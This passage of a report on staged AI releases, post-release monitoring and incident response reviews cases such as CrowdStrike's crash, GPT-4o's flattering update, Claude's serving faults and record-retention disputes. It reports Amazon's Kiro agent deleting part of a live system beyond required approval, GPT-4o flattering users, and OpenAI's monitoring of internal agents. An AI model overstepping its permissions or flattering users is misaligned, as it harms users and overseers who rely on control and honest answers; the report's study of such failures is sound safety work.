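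In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a new type of file with 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that nobody noticed because the tests and the first files allowed any value in the 21st field, so the program never had to read one. CrowdStrike released four such files in March and April without trouble. On 19 July, a new file required a specific value in that field, and the program read past the end of its data, which crashed Windows. The automated checker had passed the file because it was written for 21 values.

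CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had affected 8.5 million devices, according to an estimate in Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Withdrawing the file did not fix computers that had already crashed, and the number of computers online did not return to about 99% of its earlier level until 29 July.

Staging would almost certainly have limited the damage from this fault, because the crashes were obvious and happened soon after computers received the file. If the file had gone first to 1% of the computers it eventually hit, about 85,000 would have crashed, and a few hundred crashes would probably have been enough to reveal the problem. CrowdStrike has since started releasing these files to a small group first and then to successively larger groups, with a waiting period between them. Customers can also now choose when and where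 they receive the files.

The 8.5 million devices were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but the damage was broad because CrowdStrike's customers include many companies that run critical services, as Microsoft points out. The share of users affected can be a poor guide to how much harm results. If an AI developer's 1% trial happened to include every hospital in one region, it would put that region's healthcare at risk, so it makes sense to spread the first users across sectors and places.

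Speed still matters for security fixes. If attackers are using a new trick to break into the systems of 200 customers a day and a fix is ready, a three-day trial of the fix would allow about 600 more break-ins. A one-hour trial would allow about eight and would still catch a fault like CrowdStrike's. It would miss subtler faults, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage a faulty fix could do. AI developers face the same choice when a way around a model's safeguards starts to spread online.

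### Amazon's outages

Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in early March 2026. One of them shut shoppers out of checkout and account pages for about six hours (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, the original Financial Times report, quoted an internal briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to Roytburg, the newspaper saw two versions of the note, and the later one no longer mentioned AI. Ars Technica republished the story as *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026).

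Amazon disputed much of this. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that in that one an engineer followed wrong advice a tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. It said none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and it denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

Business Insider reported on further internal documents. The forum post *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool* reproduces one passage, about an incident on 2 March in which customers saw wrong delivery times and Amazon lost nearly 120,000 orders. An internal review named Amazon's AI tool Q as one of the primary contributors. NDTV, also citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, with two reviews before each change. That need not contradict Amazon's denial, since the review rule applies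 to all changes, not specifically to AI-assisted ones.

The public evidence does not show how much AI contributed to the outages. The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* notes that Amazon has provided no data that would allow an independent analysis. But Amazon conceded in its reply that its systems allowed one engineering team's error to have "broader impact than it should have". Staged releases are meant to prevent an error from spreading this way, whether a person or a program introduced it.

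*When the Firm Becomes the Monoculture*, a blog post by elmerdata, summarises Financial Times reporting on an earlier incident, in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and rebuilt part of a live cloud system in China in December 2025, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon normally requires two people to approve a change to a live system, but the agent had inherited an engineer's permissions and could act without their approval. Amazon called this "user error, not AI error" and blamed a misconfigured role. Whether the fault was the user's or the AI's, requiring a person to approve each stage does little to limit risk if the software can proceed without that approval.

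AI tools may also overload the checks by producing more changes. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) cites an analysis of about 22,000 developers by the company Faros AI. On teams that used AI heavily, live incidents per code change rose by 243%, and the typical review took about five times as long. These teams may differ in other ways, and Woodruff concedes that nobody can point to an outage caused by AI-written code. Still, if people read each change less carefully, more faults will reach the live trial, and more trials will have to run at the same time.

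### An update that users liked

OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o in several stages before releasing it. GPT-4o was then the main model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using each week. The company ran its standard tests and safety checks, had experts talk to the new version, and tried it on a small number of users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the test scores generally looked good and that these users seemed to like the update, but some of the experts said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, and OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response.

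The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model was endorsing users' doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

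The trial missed the fault because it treated user approval as a sign of success, and people often like being agreed with. A larger trial would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the update. The company also believes that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, helped to cause the problem. If so, OpenAI used user approval first in training that pushed the model towards flattery and then as evidence that the model was ready. The update also included several other changes. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company suspects that the combination made the model too flattering.

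A slower rollout might have helped even with the wrong condition. If OpenAI had still been limiting the update to 1% of users on Sunday, about 5 million people would have had it instead of everyone. But there would have been fewer complaints, and the company might have taken longer to notice them.

OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour such as sycophancy and deception as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, an early trial for volunteers. The main weakness in April was that the doubts of a few experienced testers counted for too little against favourable average results, and these measures give those doubts more weight. However, tests for sycophancy will not detect other faults that users like.

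Some harms also take longer to develop than a trial lasts. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A lonely user might rate a flattering chatbot highly for two months before friends notice that he has stopped calling them. In the detection formula, p for such a harm is close to zero during the first few days, and adding users does not raise it. The developer can keep a small group on the old version for several months after release and compare them with users of the new version. This costs money, and it works only if the developer measures something other than user satisfaction.

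### Triggers that come later

A fault can also lie dormant until circumstances change. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's office software suite, Microsoft 365, failed in many countries. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) traces the failure to an update for the gateway servers that carry the suite's traffic. The update passed its load tests in July and then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. The tests had concentrated on machines with fewer processor cores, where the fault was milder.

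On the day of the outage, nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of service. Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's meeting software, then moved to the same servers. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) adds a third condition, the daily peak in North American traffic. The company says it would normally have coped with all three together. With the fault present, servers froze, their traffic moved to healthy servers, and those froze too. Within two hours, more than 80% were unresponsive. The outage lasted almost 24 hours, by Woodruff's account, and also disrupted Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. Because the update was months old, the usual rollback tools could not remove it quickly, so engineers had to write a new tool.

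Three months of worldwide use had produced billions of uneventful interactions, but none under the conditions that mattered. CrowdStrike's four harmless files were similarly misleading. A developer can create unusual conditions on purpose, for instance by taking servers offline during a busy hour while engineers stand ready to restore them. It should also test on the same hardware as the live service. For an AI model, the missing condition might be a language that few of the first users speak, or a conversation much longer than those in the trial.

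### Restricting who gets a model and what it can do

In April 2026 Anthropic released its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, because it was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected such capabilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely.

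The restricted release, called Project Glasswing, let organisations that maintain critical software look for flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations received access. Unlike in an ordinary product trial, participants were mainly looking for faults in existing software rather than in the new model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, reported that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic also extended access to about 150 more organisations.

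A week later Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use. It is in the same class as Mythos but has limits on what it will do. maxrave.dev's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5, bringing a Mythos-class model to general use* reports that Fable 5's safeguards can pass some requests, in areas such as cybersecurity, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened less than 5% of the time on average. It kept another new model, Mythos 5, for a small group of vetted partners, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that the next version, Mythos 5.1, was also restricted.

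Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that a public version came less than three months after a model that Anthropic considered too disruptive for the public. The value of this delay depends on how many flaws the software's owners repaired, whereas the figure of 10,000 counts only the flaws that the partners found. The delay's value also depends on the safeguards, since defenders keep their advantage while these hold. If someone had bypassed them on the day of the public release, the original partners would have had a head start of about two months and the 150 newer ones a week.

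Anthropic can tighten these limits at any time because people use Claude through services that the company and its cloud partners control. A developer gives up that power when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It cannot recall downloaded copies, and users can remove many safeguards by training the model further. It also cannot limit publication to 1% of users at first, because anyone who downloads the weights can share them. The developer can first offer the model through its own service for a few months and publish the weights only if nothing serious goes wrong. This is worth doing, but it tests the model with its safeguards in place and reveals little about what people will do after removing them.

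### Fixed versions and retired models

Deployers can also adopt new versions in stages. Many developers let business customers stay on a chosen version of a model, so that a new release does not replace it automatically. The deployer can first test the new version on past requests, as it would a backup model. It can then send the new version copies of live requests without showing anyone the replies, and finally move a small share of its real work to the new version.

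Fixed versions also protect the sector as a whole, because deployers then change versions at different times. If 30% of deployers have moved to a new version when a fault is found in it, the other 70% have avoided the fault without needing a second supplier. However, they also keep the old version's faults for longer, including any security holes.

Fixing the version may prevent fewer changes than the customer expects. CrowdStrike let customers stay one or two versions behind on its program, but not on the files that defined what the program looked for, so a cautious customer could still receive the faulty file. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's behaviour that Sunday night through the system prompt, without replacing the model. A deployer should ask its supplier whether the safety filters, search tools and standing instructions around the model will also stay fixed.

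Small deployers also handle too few requests to find rare faults quickly. A firm that makes 500 requests a day needs 60 days to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1 request in 10,000. Few firms will wait that long, so most will depend on the developer's own trial or on reports from other customers.

Developers eventually retire old models, since keeping them running takes up chips and staff. Every deployer still using the old version must then move by the same date. Suppose a thousand firms have fixed their systems to one model version and get six months' notice. If 600 move gradually and 400 wait until the last week, those 400 will meet any fault in the replacement at the same time, when the developer's support staff are busiest. Once the old version is retired, they will also be unable to go back to it. For these firms, version fixing has postponed the simultaneous change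 it was meant to prevent.

A developer can soften this by retiring the old model on different dates for different groups of customers, and by keeping it available for a few weeks afterwards to those who need to return to it. The notice period should be at least long enough for a careful customer to run a trial and fix the problems it finds. For the small firm above, the trial alone takes 60 days.

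Providers sometimes suspend models without notice. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after launching them, and apologised to customers for the disruption. It later restored both. According to a notice about Mythos 5, a set of US organisations regained access to that model once the US government had approved. A customer that had pinned its systems to Fable 5 and carefully tested every update lost the model when everyone else did, and could keep working only if it had another model ready.

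## Monitoring systems after release

Some faults go undetected through every stage of a rollout because they are rare, slow to appear or dependent on conditions that never arose during the trial. Developers and deployers rely on monitoring to find them afterwards. Monitoring works best when a fault leaves clear traces in one company's records, and worst when a whole sector shares the same error.

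### From a log to a decision

Monitoring starts with a log of each interaction that records the request, the answer, the time, the customer and the model version. If the model is working as an agent, the log should also include the actions it took, such as the files it changed or the payments it sent. Every entry should identify the server that handled the request, since a fault may affect only some machines.

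People cannot read millions of interactions a day, so a classifier screens them first. The classifier is a program, often a small language model, that scores each interaction for a particular problem, such as a request for help with hacking. Interactions that score above a threshold go on to the next step. Lowering the threshold catches more real problems but also produces more false alarms.

Human reviewers then read some or all of the flagged cases. They should also read a random sample of the unflagged ones, which may contain problems that no classifier was built to detect. If they find nothing wrong in a sample of 3,000, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 unflagged interactions have a problem they would recognise.

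An alert goes to a named person when reviewers confirm a serious case, or when the number of flags rises well above normal. That person decides whether to keep watching, block an account, switch off a function or restore the previous version. The decision is easier if the alert lists recent changes to the system, because one of them is often the cause.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service handles 10 million interactions a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is seriously harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful interactions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

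| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 100,094 | 9,899,906 | 10,000,000 |

The classifier sounds accurate, but only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. The general formula is:

Share of alarms that are real = rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)

Here r is the proportion of interactions that are harmful, d is the proportion of harmful ones that the classifier catches, and f is the proportion of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. When harm is much rarer than false alarms, lowering f increases the share of alarms that are real far more than raising d does. In the example, halving f nearly doubles that share, whereas catching every harmful case would hardly change it.

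Many companies therefore add a second check. Suppose a slower, more careful model rereads the flagged cases, keeps 90% of the real ones and dismisses 99% of the false ones. About 1,085 cases now reach human reviewers each day, and one in 13 is real. At five minutes per case, the work takes eleven or twelve reviewers a full day. The service now misses 14 or 15 of the 100 harmful cases instead of five. If the two models make the same errors, as language models often do, the second will dismiss fewer of the first one's false alarms.

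Missed cases are hard to count. In the example, reviewers would have to read about two million unflagged interactions, on average, to find one that the classifier missed. A company can instead plant artificial cases and count how many reach a person. The count has to cover the whole process. If the logs capture 90% of activity, the classifier flags 90% of the bad cases in them, and later filters pass on 80% of those, people see only 65% of the bad cases. A company that published only the classifier's 90% would greatly overstate how much its monitoring catches.

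False alarms matter less when the aim is to detect a fault that affects many users. The classifier in the example flags about 100,000 interactions a day, and chance alone would usually change that number by only a few hundred. If a bad update adds 1,000 flags a day, the rise is noticeable even though almost every flag is false. Real traffic also varies with the weekday and the news, so it is safer to compare the old and new versions over the same hours.

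### Claude's faults in August and September 2025

Counting a classifier's flags can reveal a fault only if the fault changes what the classifier flags. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the systems that run Claude that made some of its answers worse in August and early September 2025. Anthropic took weeks to find them.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems started sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem worse, and 16% of the model's requests were misrouted in the worst hour, on 31 August. A user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had far more trouble than average. About 30% of people using the coding tool Claude Code had at least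 one message sent to the wrong server.

The other two faults began in late August. A wrong setting on some servers occasionally caused Thai or Chinese characters to appear in English answers, or obvious errors in code. Around the same time, new code for choosing each next word exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips. As a result, the model sometimes excluded the most likely word. Engineers had unknowingly been masking this fault since December 2024 with a workaround for a related problem. They removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause of that problem.

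Anthropic had run its usual tests and tried changes on small groups first. It says the tests missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and admits that it "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations". To see how noise can hide such a fault, suppose a model normally gets 80% of 1,000 test questions right, but only 60% on the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the model's expected score falls by 0.16 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points. Even if 16% do, the expected drop is only 3.2 points, which a team might dismiss as chance.

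Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and did not open an investigation until late in the month. The three faults had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

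Anthropic reversed the faulty setting on 2 September, after eight days, and deployed a fix for the misrouting on 4 September, 30 days after it began. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault appeared, the company reported in *Model output quality* (2025), the incident log on its status page, that it had identified the root causes.

The faults largely spared customers who used Claude through another company's cloud. The misrouting never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service, and it affected less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's. The other two faults affected neither service. A deployer with accounts on two clouds could therefore have avoided most of the faults by switching, but to notice that Claude's answers were getting worse, it would have needed to run its own regular test on a large set of questions with known answers.

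Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and promised to run them continuously on the live service. This should help because a test on a correctly configured server cannot reveal that real requests are going to the wrong one. The company also promised better tools for investigating complaints without exposing users' conversations.

### Summarising use without reading conversations

A developer can learn much about how people use a model without having staff read their conversations. Anthropic introduced one system for doing this, Clio, in December 2024. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out names and other private details. A program groups similar descriptions, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. The system discards groups with too few people, and analysts see only the remaining summaries and totals.

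Reporting only on groups above a minimum size protects privacy but can hide a fault. If the minimum were 500 people, the 200 pharmacists using a model to check doses would never appear as a separate group, so a fault that affected only them could be missed. Differential privacy, a stricter technique, adds random noise to the totals so that the results would be almost the same with or without any one person's data. This can also hide faults in small groups, because noise that barely changes a total of 100,000 can obscure a total of 20.

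A more recent method is meant to find faults that nobody has thought of. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to study users' responses to ChatGPT's answers. When a response suggests that ChatGPT did something wrong, the reasoning model tries to diagnose the fault. This would probably help with a fault like Claude's in 2025, when the complaints came before the diagnosis. It is less promising for flattery, since users who enjoy it have no reason to object, and for automated business processes in which no person reads the answers. It also protects privacy less than grouping does, because a model has to examine individual exchanges to find the fault.

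### Errors across different companies

A developer sees requests from all its customers but rarely learns what happened next, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan the model recommended. A deployer sees its own results, including complaints, refunds and unpaid loans, but it has fewer cases and often only one supplier. Neither can see whether other firms' systems are making mistakes in the same cases.

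Suppose two banks' systems each wrongly reject 2% of the same 10,000 loan applicants. About four people are wrongly rejected by both banks if the systems' mistakes are independent, and 200 are if the mistakes are identical, but each bank's own records contain 200 mistakes in either case.

Ross and colleagues argue that no test of a single model can detect this kind of danger. Standard benchmarks measure how well one model performs, not how closely its mistakes match those of other models. Auditors could look for correlated errors across all the models a sector uses.

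An auditor could adapt the method that Ross and colleagues used for trading decisions, which removes each model's expected response from its answers and measures how the remainders correlate between models. The auditor would give every model the same scenarios several times and average its answers to reduce randomness. The auditor would use one set of scenarios to estimate the expected responses and a separate set to measure the correlations. Some scenarios should contain misleading information, as in the simulated market.

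Ross and colleagues gave every pair of models equal weight. To assess a whole sector, an auditor should also take account of how much firms use each model:

Variance of the sector's average error = σ² × Σ wᵢwⱼρᵢⱼ

As before, σ² is the variance of a single model's error. The correlation between the errors of models i and j is ρᵢⱼ, and wᵢ is model i's share of the sector's decisions. The sum includes each model paired with itself, where the correlation is 1. The formula assumes that all firms using the same model make the same errors.

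Suppose three models have 50%, 30% and 20% of the market, each has variance σ², and each pair has a correlation of 0.5. The sector's variance is then 0.69σ². If the correlation between the two largest models rises to 0.8, the sector's variance rises to 0.78σ², while the same change between the two smallest raises it only to 0.73σ². An auditor who doesn't know the market shares could not tell which of these changes deserves more attention.

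The audit would need access to the models as firms use them, including their standing instructions and filters. It would also need data on which firms use which models, and realistic scenarios that have known correct answers and that developers have not seen. An outside laboratory could run the tests if developers gave it access, but many deployers would not reveal their suppliers unless a regulator required it.

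Tests alone would miss errors that arise only in live use. To find these errors, the auditor would need dated decisions from competing firms about comparable cases, and later evidence of which decisions were wrong. Such records contain trade secrets and personal data. The firms could disclose less by leaving out conversations and sending only a code for each case, the decision and the eventual outcome. But someone would still have to match cases between firms, and the outcome of a loan may not be known for years.

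An annual audit would also soon be out of date because developers update models often, and nobody has established what level of correlation is dangerous. Ross and colleagues leave open whether their results apply outside financial markets. Even a rough audit would still give regulators a measurement they now lack, and repeating it on the same scenarios would show whether the models in a sector were becoming more alike.

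### Monitoring AI agents inside companies

AI developers also use their own models as agents for internal work such as programming. These agents can change files and run programs, so monitoring them means checking their actions as well as their words. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the system OpenAI was using in March 2026. After an agent finished a session, a model examined its actions and written reasoning and sent suspicious cases to human reviewers. A review after the session can reveal that an agent deleted a database, but it can't prevent the deletion.

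Long tasks are also difficult to monitor because an agent can take fifty steps that each look ordinary and end up doing something nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, and added monitoring of the whole sequence of actions before allowing limited use again.

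OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) outlines the layered monitoring system the company had in place by October 2026. The first layer uses activation probes, small classifiers that look for warning signs in a model's internal calculations. Another model then acts as a reviewer, followed by an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People handle the response, so that they can intervene before an incident grows. This arrangement makes sense because, as in the false-alarm example, checks that use few resources can cover a great deal of activity, leaving fewer cases for slower checks that use more.

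OpenAI tests its agent monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic. Recorded incidents are a limited test because they include only failures that somebody has already noticed. The company also tries to avoid giving agents a reason to hide what they do, as training could if it rewarded them simply for not triggering the monitor. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), an outside review, found that monitoring covered most but not all of the agents' activity as of 21 July, when OpenAI was still expanding it.

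Analysing AI agents' transcripts can be expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated a hacking incident involving a large group of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). METR's small team used AI to analyse them, which cost roughly $400,000, and was still unsure whether it could trust the results.

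Few deployers could spend that much on one incident. They can instead write simple rules about actions, such as one that alerts a manager whenever an agent deletes more than a hundred records or sends money to a new account. These rules miss anything the deployer did not foresee, but they cost little.

### The dispute over keeping records

Monitoring requires records of how a model is used, but banks, hospitals and other businesses that handle confidential material often have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the developer does not store their prompts or the model's answers. On 9 June 2026, the day it launched Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule applied on every platform offering these models, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. It affected organisations with zero-retention agreements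 but not consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept.

Anthropic argued that it could detect some attacks only by comparing many requests. Someone trying to get past a model's safeguards may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, and a system that deletes each request immediately cannot detect the pattern. The company added in September that some attackers used login details stolen from its business customers, and that it could hardly detect this without monitoring traffic. Its staff could read stored conversations only if the system had flagged them for potentially serious harm or the customer had asked in writing, and the company logged every such access.

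Some customers found this unacceptable. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* reports that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the model while its lawyers and compliance staff reviewed the terms. According to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*, Anthropic could keep flagged content beyond thirty days, for up to two years. A stored copy can leak or become evidence in a lawsuit, and a customer can't easily check that the developer has deleted it.

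Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* reports that a researcher found the coding assistant Grok Build was uploading customers' entire code repositories. In one test, it sent 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. SpaceXAI promised to delete the data and said it kept none from customers with zero-retention agreements, but Axios notes that it was unclear how customers could verify the deletion.

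Anthropic offered a compromise on 1 September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a system that keeps the records in cloud storage controlled by the customer, where Anthropic's automatic monitoring still examines them. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* explains that flagged cases go to the customer because many customers, particularly in regulated industries, wanted their own staff to review them. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models come with a new enterprise data*. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported that by 23 November Anthropic's business customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

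Wells Fargo's security chief, quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, welcomed an arrangement in which the bank keeps its data and Anthropic runs the detection. When the plan first emerged, Popular AI (2026) objected in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* that moving a compulsory copy does not abolish it. That is correct, and it matters to a law firm that wants no record to exist, but the change removes much of the problem for a bank that already keeps similar records.

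Anthropic's case for retaining records is convincing for misuse, since some patterns appear only across many requests. But until the new system was ready, the company gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which suggests that it considered the added risk tolerable for those customers.

The dispute was about misuse, and the 30-day rule would have helped less with faults like those of 2025. Anthropic kept the data for safety purposes, not for general debugging. Even if engineers could have used it, under a 30-day limit Anthropic would have deleted the first misrouted requests on about the day it deployed its fix. Shared faults are also harder to detect when customers control the storage. If the same error appears a few times at each of 300 companies, each company's reviewers may dismiss it as a minor oddity, and the developer can spot the pattern only if its automatic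 checks can combine results from all of them.

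## Containing a failure and keeping services running

When monitoring reveals a fault, the developer has to limit the damage, often before anybody knows the cause. The most drastic option is to switch the model off, which ends the fault but also takes the model away from every hospital, bank and shop that relies on it. Whether a developer can do this safely depends largely on what its customers have prepared.

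### Planning the response

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, adapted a four-stage plan for AI developers from the methods companies use against computer break-ins.

In the preparation stage, the developer lists the serious failures it can foresee and decides what evidence of each will trigger a response. It names the people who can order that response and trains them on likely cases. It also agrees with customers on what they will use if the model becomes unavailable, and reserves the right in its contracts to restrict the model. Without such a clause, a guarantee of near-constant service could push the developer to restore a dangerous model too early.

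Monitoring and analysis follow the steps already described, which run from the first alert to a person with authority to act. They also draw on news reports and outside researchers.

Responding to a failure involves both containment, which stops the harm from spreading, and repair, which removes its cause and may take much longer. For example, closing the account of a user who is designing a dangerous pathogen contains the harm unless the user has already circulated the design. The developer also alerts the authorities and any competitors whose models may have the same flaw. If interrupting the service would endanger customers' users, the developer contacts those customers first.

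In recovery and follow-up, the developer tests the repair, ideally with outsiders' help, and decides whether to restore the model. It then works out why its earlier checks missed the problem and changes the plan accordingly.

Some responses have to be automatic because people would act too late. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a model that starts giving irrelevant answers at one in the morning. Once users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, software cuts off all but a few essential customers. The head of the security team later cuts off those customers too, without waking the chief executive. Automatic triggers also react to false alarms, so they suggest a low threshold for mild responses and a high one for shutdown.

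Some rules now require parts of such a plan. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice commit to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model if they find its risks unacceptable. Neither text focuses on the customers who would lose the service. Financial regulation does more for continuity. Shelby (2026) points out in *The AI Resilience Gap* that British and EU rules on keeping financial services running already cover the AI systems that support those services.

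### From mild restrictions to withdrawal

O'Brien and colleagues sort the possible corrections into five kinds, which a developer can combine.

| Correction | Example | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict some users | Block accounts that try to write malware | The blocked accounts, including any blocked by mistake |
| Limit request rates | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Heavy users, including legitimate businesses |
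| Remove a feature | Stop the model from setting its own sub-goals | Everyone who uses that feature |
| Forbid a use | Ban the model from high-stakes applications | Customers in those fields |
| Withdraw the model | Take it off the market, perhaps with earlier versions | Everyone |

When the developer cuts off access to a model, it can exempt an approved list of customers who provide essential services. This works well against misuse, since a power company is unlikely to be running the attack, although attackers may break into its account. But it works badly when the model itself is at fault. If a model has started recommending wrong drug doses, exempting hospitals keeps it in use where those errors do the most harm.

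Restoring an earlier version of a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, is less disruptive than withdrawing it because customers keep a working model. But the earlier version may have the same flaw, and none of these corrections works on a model whose weights the developer has published.

### When switching off does more harm

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it, and they worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models built into other services. UK Finance (2026), the British banking trade body, reports the Bank of England's similar concern that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt several firms at once.

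A developer can stop a dangerous model more easily if deployers have backups. Suppose a fault in a service with 50 million users harms 5,000 of them every hour, at a cost of €1,000 each. Leaving the service on costs €5 million an hour. If losing it costs the average user €0.50 an hour, switching it off costs €25 million an hour, and the developer seems to do less harm by leaving it on. But if nine in ten users had a backup that prevented their loss, switching it off would cost only €2.5 million an hour and would be the better choice. This comparison treats a large loss to a few people as equal to small losses spread over millions, which many people would reject. Deployers have to build their backups beforehand, because there may be only minutes left by the time the developer decides to switch the service off.

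### What deployers can prepare

A deployer can start by setting a maximum tolerable disruption for each important service, which British financial regulators call an impact tolerance. Suppose a bank decides it can go four hours without screening payments for fraud. If it needs 90 minutes to notice a failure, 30 minutes to decide what to do and an hour to call in staff, the backup has one hour left to start working properly.

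A time limit alone doesn't catch a model that keeps answering but gets worse. Shelby gives the example of a lender that moves into a new group of customers. Its credit model scores every application on time, but the scores become less accurate for the new group. Because the service never stops, the lender never exceeds its time limit. Shelby recommends that firms also set a limit on errors and switch to the backup when regular tests show that the model has exceeded it.

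A supplier's outage leaves less time to react than correlated errors do. A workshop described in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) contrasted trouble that spreads within minutes of an outage with errors that build up slowly across firms.

Shelby asks how a firm would continue without each AI system. The firm might switch to another model, or return to a simpler method such as fixed rules or manual work. If it can do neither, he calls the dependency irreducible. He proposes that firms redesign critical services to avoid such dependencies, or at least tell their boards about them. His framework is a proposal illustrated with invented cases, so its value in practice is still unknown.

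A simpler backup model can keep the most important part of a service running. For example, a translation service might offer only its ten most used languages. The deployer can queue work that can wait, such as invoices, until the main model returns. Queued requests should expire once they are no longer useful, such as a card payment awaiting approval after the customer has left the shop. The deployer should also empty the queue gradually, because sending everything at once could overload the model again. Automatic retries can also cause overload. If every program retries a failed request three times, a failing service can receive four times its normal traffic.

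### Backups that are too small for a shared failure

Suppose a human team can handle 20 cases an hour, and ordinary failures of an AI system send it five, so the team is busy a quarter of the time. Then a shared fault sends it 500 cases an hour.

Backlog = (cases arriving per hour − cases handled per hour) × hours

After two hours the backlog is (500 − 20) × 2 = 960 cases. If the fault ends then and ordinary failures continue, the team can clear 15 old cases an hour and needs 64 hours of continuous work to clear the backlog. Doubling the team's capacity to 40 cases an hour would reduce the two-hour backlog only to 920. Noticing the fault and stopping the flow of cases after 15 minutes would reduce it to 120.

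Reducing the number of cases that reach the team helps more than adding people. If a fixed rule could safely settle 96% of cases, only 20 an hour would be left for the team, and no backlog would form.

Automatic backup systems can run out of capacity. OpenAI traced a 57-minute outage on 19 July 2026 to maintenance by its cloud provider, which made one copy of a regional database unavailable. The region's remaining database capacity was too small for the full workload, and the automatic failover moved too little traffic to other regions. Engineers began moving traffic by hand 38 minutes after the outage started, and service recovered fully 19 minutes later.

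### The San Francisco power cut

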